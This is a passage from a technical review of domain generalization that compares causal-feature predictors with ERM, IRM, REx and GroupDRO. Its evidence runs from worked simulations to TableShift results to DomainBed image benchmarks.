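The explicit model leaves out two of the target's causes, A and Z, so it also isn't the predictor that the theorem describes. Here the omission makes the model less accurate but no less stable. The hospital does not affect age, insurance or laboratory results, so X₁ carries the same information about the missing causes at every hospital.

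Methods that look for invariant relations have the same difficulty. Slavutsky and Blei (2026) point out in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* that when a hospital directly affects the label, generally no representation of the patient's features makes the label independent of the hospital. IRM then has no such representation to find. GroupDRO doesn't need an invariant relation, but its guarantee covers only mixtures of its training groups.

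Including E in the model solves the problem for hospitals in the training data. Given X₁ and E, the risk of readmission follows one fixed rule. But that rule has a separate policy effect for each hospital, and the records of hospitals 0 and 1 contain no information about the effect at hospital 2.

### What happens when the model meets hospital number 2

The explicit model's prediction for hospital 2 depends on how the developer encodes E. If E is a number in a linear model, the fitted line passes through 0.2 at hospital 0 and 0.8 at hospital 1, so it gives 1.4 at hospital 2, where the true value is −0.3. If each hospital instead has its own yes-or-no column, the model falls back on a baseline for an unfamiliar hospital, and this might be hospital 0's value of 0.2.

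Suppose the policy effects are added to the log-odds of readmission, as in logistic regression. Laboratory results contribute −1 to the log-odds for half the patients at hospital 2 and +1 for the other half. The model estimates these contributions exactly, so its only error is in the policy effect.

| Policy effect the model assumes | Risk for low-risk patients | Risk for high-risk patients | Brier score | Robustness score |
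|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (line through hospitals 0 and 1) | 60% | 92% | 0.300 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 (average of hospitals 0 and 1) | 38% | 82% | 0.220 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 (same as hospital 0) | 31% | 77% | 0.205 | 0.59 |
| −0.3 (true value) | 21% | 67% | 0.195 | 0.61 |

With a policy effect of 1.4, the model does worse than one that gives everybody a 50% risk, but it still ranks the patients well. All the patients at hospital 2 have the same E, so an error in the policy effect moves all their predictions in the same direction and leaves their order unchanged. The AUC within hospital 2 would therefore be the same in all four rows.

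The robustness score therefore partly measures whether a model gets the new hospital's overall readmission rate right. This matters if doctors use the probabilities directly, but not if they only want to find the 10% of patients at highest risk. An error in the overall rate is also easy to fix. In the example, 44% of the patients at hospital 2 are readmitted. If the hospital knows that rate, it can lower the model's constant until the average prediction is 44%, even without knowing which patients returned. This brings the policy effect to −0.3.

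In the reported ranking, the ordinary model had the worst robustness score of the five. This suggests that the explicit model did not use E as a plain number in a linear model. If it had, it would have extrapolated from E and probably done at least as badly at hospital 2 as the ordinary model. The ordinary model doesn't receive E, but it makes the same extrapolation from X₂, which rises by 1.5 with each hospital number. Its extrapolation is weaker because X₂ is noisy.

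### Why the implicit method may have won

Binkyte and colleagues attribute the implicit method's greater robustness to the variety of its training environments. Training on more hospitals tends to reduce a model's reliance on X₂, but this can't explain why the implicit method beat the explicit model, which doesn't use X₂.

The four synthetic hospitals are a more likely explanation. They could give the model a better estimate of a typical hospital's policy. For example, if their policy effects are mostly below 0.2, the model's baseline would move closer to hospital 2's −0.3. They could also bring hospital 2 within the range of the training data. If X₂ continues to rise by 1.5 per hospital, its average runs from 4.5 at hospital 3 to 9 at hospital 6. Hospital 2, with an average of 3, would then fall within the range of the implicit method's training hospitals but outside that of the other methods.

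Binkyte and colleagues could easily create new hospitals because they had written the equations for the old ones. A real developer would have to collect records from four more hospitals or know enough about the mechanisms to simulate them. Replacing Z with a random draw also takes causal knowledge, because the developer has to identify insurance as a proxy for age and estimate how common each type of insurance is in each age group.

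Three further comparisons would show what caused the difference:

- A model that uses X₁ alone, trained on hospitals 0 and 1. This would show whether including E hurt the explicit model at hospital 2.
- The explicit model's features, X₁ and E, trained on all six hospitals. This would show whether the implicit method still wins when both methods have the same data.
- Ordinary training on the implicit method's data, including the random draws of Z. This would show whether GroupDRO adds anything to the extra data.

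Without these comparisons, the result supports only the view that data from more hospitals can help more than knowing which features to use. It doesn't show that training without a graph is better than training with one.

Binkyte and colleagues describe the simulation as a proof of concept and list several of its limits. They tested only one linear causal model, with one graph and one set of coefficients, noise levels and base rates. They gave the explicit model the true graph, which a real developer would have to learn or guess. In this simulation, fairness and privacy both depend on Z, so any method that stops using Z improves both.

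### Modelling the hospital's effect instead of removing it

Slavutsky and Blei propose a method for cases like this, in which the hospital affects the target directly. Their random-intercept model has two parts:

log-odds of Y = f(x) + γₑ, where γₑ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance σ².

The neural network f is the same at every hospital, and γₑ is a separate constant for each hospital, much like the policy effect in the readmission simulation. Training estimates f and σ². For a new hospital, the model averages its prediction over all the values γₑ might take. Suppose f(x) = 1.5, which means a risk of 82% at a hospital with γₑ = 0. If σ = 1, the averaged prediction is about 78%, which is less extreme because the new hospital's policy is unknown.

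In a simulation with direct effects of this kind, ERM, V-REx and IRM had risks far above the lowest achievable, while the random-intercept model came close to it. This model is designed for good average performance over hospitals drawn from the same population as the training hospitals, so it offers no worst-case guarantee. It also assumes that the hospital's constant is unrelated to the patients' features. It needs a reasonable number of hospitals, because two give a very rough estimate of σ².

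### When some causes are missing

Other simulations keep the target's mechanism fixed, as the theorem requires. Yang and colleagues, for example, change only the mechanism of a variable the target causes, so the causal predictor's error stays constant, as in the earlier two-feature example.

Even with a fixed mechanism, the recorded causes may not be the best features if other causes are missing. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, simulate a target with two causes, C₁ and C₂, and a third variable X that depends on both:

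Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise

X = C₁ − C₂ + noise

C₁, C₂ and both noise terms have variance 1. The developer has data on C₂ and X but not C₁. A model restricted to recorded causes uses C₂ alone. A model that also uses X can estimate C₁, because X + C₂ equals C₁ plus noise. With unlimited training data that contains no shifts, the best prediction from both features is 1.5 C₂ + 0.5 X. The expected squared errors can be calculated from the equations.

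| Change in the new environment | C₂ alone | C₂ and X |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 |
| The mean of C₁ moves by δ | 2 + δ² | 1.5 + δ²/4 |
| C₂ gains extra noise of variance δ² | 2 | 1.5 |
| X gains extra noise of variance δ² | 2 | 1.5 + δ²/4 |

X does not cause Y, but using it lowers the error in the first three rows. If the missing cause shifts by δ = 4, the error is 18 with C₂ alone and 5.5 with C₂ and X. C₂ alone does better only when X has extra noise and δ is above about 1.4. Zuo and Wang found the same pattern in 1,000 simulated replications, with 100 observations in each environment.

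They propose choosing the features separately for each new environment, using its unlabelled data. For example, if X has become noisier, its variance is larger than in training and its correlation with C₂ is weaker. Their method learns from many training environments which of these signs mean the model should drop X.

Some shifts look identical in the unlabelled data. Extra noise of variance 16 in X raises the variance of X from 3 to 19, and the same amount of extra noise in C₁ has the same effect on the joint distribution of X and C₂. The model should drop X in the first case, where the error is 2 without it and 5.5 with it, but keep X in the second, where the error is 18 without it and 5.5 with it. Zuo and Wang prove that when two such shifts have the same effect on the unlabelled data, no summary of that data can guide the choice. The developer needs some labels from the new environment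 or outside knowledge of what has changed.

### Six linear tests of invariance methods

Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021), in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, wrote six small problems to check whether multi-environment methods can ignore spurious features when the truth is known. There are three basic problems:

- **Causes and effects.** The target is a number, and the features are five of its causes and five of its effects. The noise in the causes and in the target differs between environments. This is a larger version of the example in which REx relied on the symptom.
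- **Cows and camels.** Five features describe the animal and determine the label exactly, but their values are a hundredth the size of those of the five background features. The usual background appears with 95%, 97% or 99% of the animals, depending on the environment.
- **Small margin.** Five features separate two classes by a small distance that is the same in every environment. Five others usually separate them by a larger distance, but in a different direction in each environment.

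Each problem also has a scrambled version, in which a fixed rotation mixes all ten features. No single column is then purely spurious, so a method has to learn a representation instead of selecting columns.

The standard set-up has three environments with 10,000 examples each. Aubin and colleagues shuffled the spurious features between examples in the test data, so a model that relies on them makes errors. They compared ERM and IRMv1 with two methods that use gradients, the directions in which training would change the model. ANDMask changes the model only in directions that most environments' gradients share. IGA penalises differences between the environments' gradients. The oracle is ERM trained on data in which the spurious features are also shuffled.

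The table gives errors averaged over the three environments. The first two rows are squared errors, and the others are percentages of wrong classifications.

| Problem | ERM | IRMv1 | ANDMask | IGA | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects | 13.4 | 11.2 | 10.6 | 17.5 | 10.4 |
| Causes and effects, scrambled | 13.3 | 11.1 | 11.2 | 17.7 | 10.5 |
| Cows and camels | 42% | 45% | 44% | 45% | 0% |
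| Cows and camels, scrambled | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% | 0% |
| Small margin | 48% | 49% | 34% | 47% | 0% |
| Small margin, scrambled | 48% | 49% | 47% | 48% | 0% |

IRMv1 clearly improves on ERM only in the two versions of the causes-and-effects problem. ANDMask improves on ERM there and also in the unscrambled small-margin problem, although its error in the small-margin problem varied widely between repetitions. Most of the error in the causes-and-effects problem is noise that no method can remove. The oracle's errors in the three environments are 0.05, about 11.3 and about 20, which is what the target's own noise would produce. ERM's error exceeds the oracle's by about 2.9, IRMv1's by 0.7 and ANDMask's by 0.2.

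In most of the classification problems, all four methods do little better than guessing. A developer with a correct graph could solve the unscrambled versions by deleting the five spurious columns, which would give about the same result as the oracle. The graph is therefore very useful in these problems, because it provides the information that the other methods fail to find. The scrambled versions have no spurious columns to delete, so the developer would need to know how to undo the rotation as well as which original variables are causes.

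The failure may be partly due to how Aubin and colleagues chose the settings. For each method, they tried 20 random settings and kept the one with the lowest error on validation data from the training environments. The spurious features still predict the target in those data, so this procedure favours settings that let the model use them. Developers have the same problem in practice, because they have no labelled data from the new hospital to help them choose the strength of a penalty.

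More environments help in some problems. In the small-margin problem, IRMv1 and ANDMask come close to the best possible result with about six environments, one more than the number of spurious features. This agrees with Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorem, which requires more environments than spurious features in a similar linear model. Scrambling makes ANDMask fail here but does not affect IRMv1. In the cows-and-camels problem, ERM does better than both methods even with more environments. That problem is hard partly because the animal features are so small that a model needs very large weights to use them.

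Xiao and Madhyastha's controlled study, *A call for better unit testing for invariant risk minimisation* (2021), found that small changes to the optimal predictor could make IRMv1 unstable, and that it sometimes generalised to new environments worse than ERM did.

The tests also differ in what they treat as invariant. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) leaves out both versions of the causes-and-effects problem because the target's distribution given its causes varies between environments, even though the distribution's mean does not.

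Later methods have solved versions of the tests that suit their assumptions. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2022) introduces ISR, a method that looks for the part of the data containing only invariant features. One version, ISR-Cov, relies on an assumption that the small-margin problem does not satisfy, so the paper modifies the problem to satisfy it. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023) reports that ISR-Cov matches the oracle on the modified problem with only two environments, even after scrambling, while the other methods do about as well as they did on the original.

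## Do predictors built on causes hold up better on real tabular data?

Nobody knows the true causal graph behind real records, so researchers have to use published research and common sense to judge which features are causes. Nastl and Hardt did this for 16 prediction tasks and trained 42,000 models. They found no task on which a model restricted to causes predicted better in the held-out environment than a model with all available features.

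### The tasks

Every task is to predict the answer to a yes-or-no question about each row of a table, where a row usually represents a person. Fourteen come from TableShift, a benchmark built from sources such as census surveys and intensive-care records. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) introduced it in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*. Six of the tasks are shown below, with the number of features on each of three lists that Nastl and Hardt drew up.

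| Question | Training environments | Held-out environment | All | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this person have diabetes? | White respondents | Respondents of other races | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Will this diabetic patient return within 30 days? | 20 sources of admission, such as referral by a doctor | Emergency room | 46 | 42 | 5 |
| Will this intensive-care patient die in hospital? | Other types of insurance | Medicare | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |
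| Does this worker earn at least $56,000? | Eight US regions | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Does this person on a low income have public health insurance? | People without a disability | People with a disability | 19 | 16 | 8 |
| Will this pupil solve an online exercise at the first attempt? | About 700 schools | 10 other schools | 15 | 13 | 9 |

Gardner and colleagues looked for splits that make ordinary models lose accuracy. If there was no obvious split, they held out each value of a variable in turn and chose the one that caused the largest loss for tree-based models. Dividing the sepsis records by hospital caused no loss, so they divided them by length of stay. This should, if anything, put models with all the features at a disadvantage, because the splits were chosen based on how much accuracy such models lost.

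Few of the tasks involve a new hospital. The readmission records, for example, come from 130 hospitals and other facilities, but the held-out environment consists of a different kind of patient.

### Sorting the features

Nastl and Hardt call a feature causal if it almost certainly affects the target and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue. The arguably causal list contains these features and two other kinds: features that affect the target but that the target may affect in return, and features that plausibly affect it. A feature is anti-causal if the target almost certainly affects it and the reverse is hard to argue. For diabetes, the sorting looks like this:

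| Group | Features | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Sex, education, marital status, former smoking | Research links them to the risk of diabetes, and diabetes is unlikely to change them |
| Added to the arguably causal list | Obesity, diet, exercise, alcohol, current smoking, mental health and others | They affect the risk, but a diagnosis can change people's habits, and insulin can raise their weight |
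| Anti-causal | High blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease, stroke, health insurance | Diabetes raises the risk of the illnesses, and its cost encourages people to get insurance |

The strict list leaves out obesity, a major cause of diabetes, because diabetes may also cause obesity. The list is therefore a poor approximation of the causal parents. The arguably causal list is closer but may include some effects. Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that both lists are approximations.

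For each task and feature list, they trained 12 or 23 types of model, including boosted decision trees, neural networks and, for tasks with several training environments, IRM and REx. They tried 50 settings for each type and kept the one with the highest accuracy on validation data from the training environments. They also added the best published results for TableShift, which gives the list of all features a slight advantage because those results came from models that used all of them.

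### The results

"Best" in this table includes ties within the margin of error.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy in the training and held-out environments, all three lists | All features best in 16 of 16 tasks |
| The same, arguably causal against causal | Arguably causal best in 16 of 16 |
| Causal list against always predicting the majority label | About the same in 7 of 16 |
| Shift gap, all features against causal | Clearly smaller loss with all features in 7 of 16 |
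| Shift gap, all features against arguably causal | No clear difference in 15 of 16 |
| Held-out accuracy after adding anti-causal features to the causal ones | Higher in 5 of 5 |
| IRM, REx and three similar methods against standard models on the arguably causal list | No improvement in 8 of 8 |

The strict causal list did badly, but the arguably causal list often performed close to the full set of features. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) partly retested this in *When Shift Happens*, which gives an idea of the size of these differences. They trained five methods on the three lists and averaged the held-out accuracy over eight TableShift tasks.

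| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| GroupDRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| V-REx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

In the training environments, XGBoost scores 4.0 percentage points lower with the strict list than with all the features. In the held-out environments it scores 7.1 points lower, so the strict list also widens the shift gap. With the arguably causal list, the drops are 0.4 and 0.3 points. Three of the five methods do slightly better in the held-out environments with this list than with all the features. But these figures are averages over five random settings per method, without tuning or error bars, so differences of about a point may be noise.

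The original TableShift experiments also show how IRM and REx fail on such data. On the diabetes task, IRM, REx and two unrelated methods were all right about 87.3% of the time in training and 82.6% in the held-out environment. Nastl and Hardt report the same 4.7-point drop for always predicting the majority label, so the four methods had probably learned to predict that nobody has diabetes. On a task about colleges with low graduation rates, IRM's accuracy fell from 87.9% to 74.6% and XGBoost's from 94.2% to 83.0%.

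Gardner and colleagues found that the robust methods that narrowed the shift gap did so through lower accuracy in training, not higher accuracy in the new environment. On the tasks with several training environments, a method's average accuracy in training had a correlation of 0.96 with its average held-out accuracy. A developer who gives up training accuracy for stability is therefore likely to lose held-out accuracy too, at least with shifts like these.

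### Why effects of the target help

The anti-causal features alone predicted no better than always guessing the majority label in the training environments, and in two of the five tasks they did extremely badly in the held-out environment. Yet adding them to the causal features improved held-out accuracy in every task, which Nastl and Hardt call astounding.

Part of the explanation may be that a feature can be informative without improving accuracy. About 13% of the people in the diabetes training data have the disease. If high blood pressure triples the odds, the chance of diabetes rises to 31%, but "no diabetes" is still the best guess, so this symptom alone has no effect on accuracy. If obesity triples the odds again, the chance becomes 57% and the best guess changes to "diabetes". Nastl and Hardt also checked balanced accuracy, which gives both labels equal weight, and their conclusions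 held.

The other part is the break-even point from the earlier two-feature example. Dropping a symptom improves a model only when the symptom becomes much noisier, and the links between diabetes and the illnesses it causes may not differ that much between racial groups.

Some features that are neither causes nor effects also helped. Nastl and Hardt removed features one at a time and found that held-out accuracy fell in the income task when they removed marital status or the survey year, and in the sepsis task when they removed the hospital's identity. They suggest that such features carry information about things the tables do not record, such as the state of the economy or the kind of patients a hospital treats.

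### What causal discovery found

An algorithm might choose causes better than people do. Nastl and Hardt tried three algorithms: invariant causal prediction (ICP); the PC algorithm, which builds a graph from tests of which variables are independent given others; and FCI, a version of PC that allows for hidden variables.

| Algorithm | Tasks it could run on | Tasks for which it returned any causal parents |
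|---|---|---|
| ICP | 6 | 1 |
| PC | 14 | 4 |
| FCI | 14 | 1 |

Some of the causal parents the algorithms selected were plainly wrong. PC and FCI both identified high blood pressure as the only cause of diabetes. For unemployment, ICP selected a person's position in the household and whether the person had worked the week before. The second of these is a result of unemployment. ICP's guarantee against such errors does not apply here, because the environments were levels of education, which directly affect people's chances of finding work.

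ICP rejected every subset of features in four of its six tasks, so whichever features it used, their relation to the target differed between training environments. This may mean that no invariant set existed, but in a large sample even a trivial difference between regions can lead to a rejection, and the sample for the income task had 121,154 people.

Newer algorithms based on score matching, which use the slopes of the data's log density, ran into practical limits. One would have needed 2.88 tebibytes of memory for the income task. On samples of 1,000 people, a second algorithm found no causes of diabetes or income, and the only cause of unemployment it found was being born in South Dakota.

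### Could wrong lists explain the result?

Nastl and Hardt trained another 468,000 models, most of them to test whether mistakes in the lists mattered. They dropped each feature from the causal lists in turn, added features to the arguably causal lists one at a time, and tried 500 random subsets of the features on each of 14 tasks. Almost none of these selections beat the full set of features. The random subsets are weak evidence, however, because the 23 features of the income task alone have more than eight million subsets.

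The one exception was the task about online exercises, where models did better without the feature that records which skill an exercise tests, even though the skill is clearly a cause of whether the pupil succeeds. The mix of skills differs greatly between the training schools and the new ones. Even if each skill's effect is the same everywhere, a model may have had too few examples of the skills that matter in the new schools to estimate their effects well.

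A more serious limit on the study is that many of its splits change the target's own mechanism, while the worst-case theorem for causal predictors holds only if that mechanism stays fixed. For example, a disability can qualify a person for public health insurance, so the mechanism for insurance differs between people with and without a disability, and the share who have public insurance differs by about 41 percentage points. Similarly, the hypertension task trains on people of normal weight or below and tests on people who are overweight or obese, and obesity raises blood pressure.

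In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, where the causal graph was known, predictors using all features did best under most kinds of shift. Those using causal features alone did best only when the shift was strong and confined to the anti-causal features.

They also suggest why using all features might be the right choice. If the environments differ in how common each combination of features is, but the target's distribution given all the features stays the same, the best classifier for one environment is also the best for the others. The developer's goal is then to approximate that classifier, and leaving out informative features makes this harder.

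### The reply: were the causes unstable?

Machlanski and colleagues argue that the result does not contradict causal theory, because many of the features on the causal lists were not stable. They examined income, public insurance and voting, three tasks on which models using all features had the largest advantage. Nastl and Hardt had published a "concept shift" score for each feature, calculated after their experiments. Concept shift is a change in the distribution of the target given the features.

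Some features on the causal lists have high scores, such as place of birth and race in the income task, and age and difficulties with vision and thinking in the insurance task. Many features on neither list have scores close to zero. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the lists contain mistakes or that unrecorded variables disturb the relations. They think models with all the features did better because they could use stable features that the lists left out.

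Their small simulation, in which the causal predictor did better only after a sign change, uses the equation

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r stands for the features they call non-causal, and s is 1 in training and either 1 or −1 in the test.

With a single r, we can calculate how much change it takes. Let a = b = 1, and let x, r and the noise be independent with variance 1. The expected squared error is then 1 + s² for the model with x alone and 1 + (1 − s)² for the model with both x and r.

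| s in the new environment | x alone | x and r |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| −1 | 2.00 | 5.00 |

The relation does not have to reverse. The causal predictor does better as soon as r has lost more than half of its effect.

### What the concept-shift score measures

The reply depends on the scores, and these do not measure concept shift. Gardner and colleagues designed the measure, which works as follows:

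1. Train a neural network on data from the training environments.
2. Feed it the features from the training and held-out environments, and record the activity of one of its inner layers.
3. Compare the average and the spread of this activity between the two.

None of these steps uses the target's values in the held-out environment, so the score cannot show whether the relation between features and target has changed. In the simulation above, changing s from 1 to −1 reverses the relation but leaves x and r unchanged, so the score would be zero. Conversely, place of birth can get a high score simply because people in New England were born in different places from people in the rest of the country, even if birthplace affects income in the same way everywhere.

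Gardner and colleagues themselves describe the score as an approximation that cannot show which type of shift causes a loss of accuracy. Across their 15 tasks, it has a correlation of 0.99 with their measure of covariate shift, which is a change in the features' own distribution. This correlation is weak evidence against the score, because the two intensive-care tasks have values in the tens of billions on both measures, and these two points alone would produce a correlation of about 0.99. The score's definition is a better reason to doubt it. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) still uses the score to measure concept shift.

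Even a score that used the target's values could mislead if it were computed one feature at a time. Suppose Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise in every region, and both causes have variance 1. Regressing Y on X₁ alone gives a slope of 1.5 in a region where the causes have a correlation of 0.5, and a slope of 1 in a region where they are uncorrelated. X₁ looks unstable only because the regression leaves out X₂. A proper check is to test whether the target's distribution given the whole set of features is the same everywhere, as ICP does.

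The general argument of Machlanski and colleagues still holds. Prediction depends on stable relations, and non-causal relations can be stable too. *Feature salience* (2026) describes one way this happens: if a hidden variable affects both a feature and the target through fixed biological mechanisms, the resulting correlation may well hold in other demographic groups. But the scores do not show that this is why predictors using all features did best on these 16 tasks.

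### Hidden confounding

Reddy and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that the distribution of hidden confounders differs between environments. The true causal effect of a feature can then be a bad basis for prediction, as in Rothenhäusler and colleagues' example.

Suppose the average severity of patients' illness, u, is 0, 2 and 4 at three hospitals, and nobody records it. Hospitals with sicker patients give higher doses of a drug. A patient's dose is X = u + individual variation with variance 1, and the patient's health afterwards is Y = X − 2u. Within each hospital, higher doses go with better health. In the pooled data, they go with worse health because the hospitals that give high doses have the sickest patients. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. The table gives the errors at a fourth hospital, where u = 6.

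| Predictor | Rule learned from the three hospitals | Squared error at the fourth |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled regression on the dose | −1.1 − 0.45X | 6.9 |
| True causal effect of the dose | X − 4 | 64 |
| Dose and the hospital's average dose | X − 2 × average dose | 0 |

The causal rule correctly predicts that raising a patient's dose by one unit improves the patient's health by one unit. But it predicts that the fourth hospital's patients, who get the highest doses, will be the healthiest, when they are the sickest. The pooled rule gets the sign of the dose's effect wrong but predicts health better, because dose is correlated with severity. The last rule predicts best by using a hospital's average dose as a proxy for severity. The hospital can calculate that average without knowing any outcomes.

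Reddy and colleagues ran a simulation of this kind. Ordinary regression on X learned the wrong sign, and IRM, V-REx and GroupDRO behaved similarly. Adding summary statistics of X for each environment recovered the right relation, and adding a proxy for the hidden variable improved the predictions further. This fits the finding that year, marital status and hospital were useful features in the 16 tasks.

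Their evidence for hidden confounding in the real data is weaker. They estimate that the distributions of the features, of the target, and of each given the other all differ between environments in eight TableShift tasks. Hidden confounding would produce this pattern, but so would environments that affect the target directly, as disability affects insurance. Seven of their eight estimates of concept shift are also about 2, which is impossible because the measure cannot exceed 1 bit for a yes-or-no target.

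They also present a proof that models should learn relations specific to each environment. The proof relies on two inequalities that can both hold only if knowing the environment does not change how informative the features are about the target. That condition fails in the dose example, where knowing the hospital makes it possible to determine a patient's health exactly from the dose. The advice may be sound, but examples like this one support it better than the proof does.

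### Tabular foundation models

More recent research uses tabular foundation models, which are trained on many tables and can then make predictions on a new one with little or no further training. *TabMF* (2026) uses these models to represent each dataset as a point in space. Across nine TableShift tasks, those with a larger distance between the training and held-out data generally had larger published losses of accuracy (rank correlation 0.93). A developer with data from a new hospital could measure this distance to see whether a model may do badly there. However, the result comes from only nine tasks, and the distance does not show which features to drop.

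### Where causal knowledge has helped

Causal methods have performed better on some real datasets, but the improvements are partial. Two examples discussed earlier are graph surgery on bike-rental records and Yang and colleagues' combined method on gene-perturbation data. Neither method simply restricts the model to features that someone has labelled as causes.

*CAFE* (2026), which also uses causal structure more loosely, describes a program that combines existing columns into new features, guided by an approximate causal graph. The researchers trained models on census data from California and tested them on Texas and Ohio, and also trained on 2014 data and tested on 2018. Models using the program's features kept 91.4% to 95.2% of their original performance. A rival program that builds features from correlations did worse than the original columns alone in two of the three shifts. When the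 researchers artificially disturbed the features without changing the mechanisms, the causal version lost a quarter to a third as much performance as the strongest correlation-based programs. That test favors causal methods by design, so the census results are better evidence.

Nastl and Hardt themselves point to two medical cases that might favour causal methods. In one, Nestor and colleagues trained models on intensive-care records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. The hospital changed its record system in 2008, and models that used the raw entries became much less accurate. Models held up surprisingly well if experts had first grouped the entries into clinical concepts, so that different ways of recording the same bodily quantity counted as one feature. To group them, the experts had to know which entries measure the same quantity, but not whether that quantity causes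 death.

In the other case, Cooper and colleagues used records from 78 hospitals to predict which pneumonia patients were at low risk of dying and could safely stay at home. In such records, patients with a history of asthma die less often than others, because hospitals send them straight to intensive care. Doctors who followed a model that had learned this pattern would send asthmatic patients home without the treatment that had protected them. Restricting the model to causes would not prevent the mistake, since asthma does affect the risk of death. The developer would have to include the treatment in the model and predict what happens without it.

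## What works for images and text, where no full graph can be drawn?

A colour photograph 224 pixels wide and 224 high consists of about 150,000 numbers. A causal graph over them would be useless even if someone could draw it, because one pixel does not cause another. As Arjovsky and colleagues point out, the causes and effects are among the things in front of the camera, such as the animal, the grass and the light. Text has the same problem. The words of a film review depend on the reviewer's writing style and opinion of the film, and arrows between words would not show which words reliably indicate that opinion.

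For images and text, the practical alternative to multi-environment training is therefore ERM. Developers usually apply it to a pretrained model, which has already learned general features from a large dataset and needs only a shorter round of training, called fine-tuning, on the new task.

### Small graphs over concepts

Researchers draw causal graphs for images using concepts as the variables. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, use a graph like the one behind Zhang and colleagues' account of data augmentation, in which only some of the factors that produce an image determine its label. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization*, draw the arrows the other way, from the image to the features that a model computes from it. Both graphs explain what a method should keep and discard, but they do not identify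 the pixels that show what determines the label, so the method still has to learn that from data.

Qin and colleagues use their graph to reweight the training images. Suppose half the images show a 0 and half show a 1, with 90% of the 0s in red and 90% of the 1s in green. Each image gets a weight of 1 divided by the probability of its digit given its colour. The weight is about 1.1 for a red 0 and 10 for a green 0. All four combinations of digit and colour then have the same total weight, so colour no longer predicts the digit.

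Nobody has labeled the spurious feature in photographs, so Qin and colleagues estimate the weights with a clustering algorithm and a Fourier transform, which separates coarse patterns in an image from fine ones. They report that the weights improved several existing methods. But if the patterns belong to the object rather than its background, the weights remove the wrong correlation.

### IRM's success on Colored MNIST

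IRM's best-known success is on Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues made from a standard collection of handwritten digits:

1. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and the digits 5 to 9 the other.
2. They flipped a random quarter of the labels, so that a digit's shape predicts its label only 75% of the time.
3. They coloured each image red or green. Colour matches the final label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

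In training, colour is therefore a better guide than shape, with an average of 85% against 75%.

| Model | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

ERM relied on colour and did far worse than guessing in the test environment. Compared with ERM, IRM was about 17 percentage points less accurate in training but about 50 points more accurate in the test, which brought it within about 6 points of the model given no colour information.

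The conditions suited IRM unusually well. There was one spurious feature, its strength clearly differed between the two training environments, and the relation between shape and label was exactly the same in every environment. The result also needed careful tuning. Arjovsky and colleagues found their settings by a random search over 50 trials. *Fishr* (2021) lists these settings, which include a penalty weight of about 91,257 and a warm-up of 190 training steps.

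IRM was less successful in other researchers' tests on a variant in which each label has two colours. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) describes two ways of dividing those images into environments. IRM did no better than ERM with either, although a model trained on grey images worked perfectly.

### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), two of the four researchers behind IRM, tested it against other methods under equal conditions. Their paper, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, introduced DomainBed, a set of programs for running such comparisons. It initially covered nine methods and seven image datasets. Two of the datasets, Colored MNIST and a version with rotated digits, are artificial. The other five are collections of pictures, such as PACS, whose environments are photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, and Terra Incognita, whose environments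 are wildlife cameras at different places.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out each environment in turn and trained on the rest. They tried 20 random settings for every method and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 neural networks in total. For the five picture collections, they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 network and varied the training images by cropping, flipping and recolouring them.

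The table shows accuracy in held-out environments, averaged over the seven datasets. Each row uses a different way of choosing among the 20 settings.

| Data used to choose the settings | ERM | IRM | GroupDRO | Highest of the nine methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back images from the training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 67.2% |
| Each training environment in turn, left out of training | 63.8% | 62.9% | 61.8% | 64.7% |
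| Images from the test environment | 68.9% | 69.2% | 68.4% | 69.4% |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one percentage point in any row. On four datasets, ERM also beat the best results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz could find in earlier papers. It scored 85.7% on PACS, for example, where the best earlier result was 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz credit the larger network, the varied images and thorough tuning, and they acknowledge that rival methods might benefit from these too. Many earlier papers that claimed progress had compared a new method with a weak version of ERM.

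### Choosing a model without data from the test environment

On Colored MNIST, the choice of settings, such as the strength of IRM's penalty, matters more than the choice of method. Choosing settings was already a problem in the linear tests of invariance methods.

| Data used to choose the settings | ERM | IRM | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back images from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% | 52.0% |
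| Each training environment in turn, left out of training | 34.2% | 36.3% | 32.2% |
| Images from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% | 61.2% |

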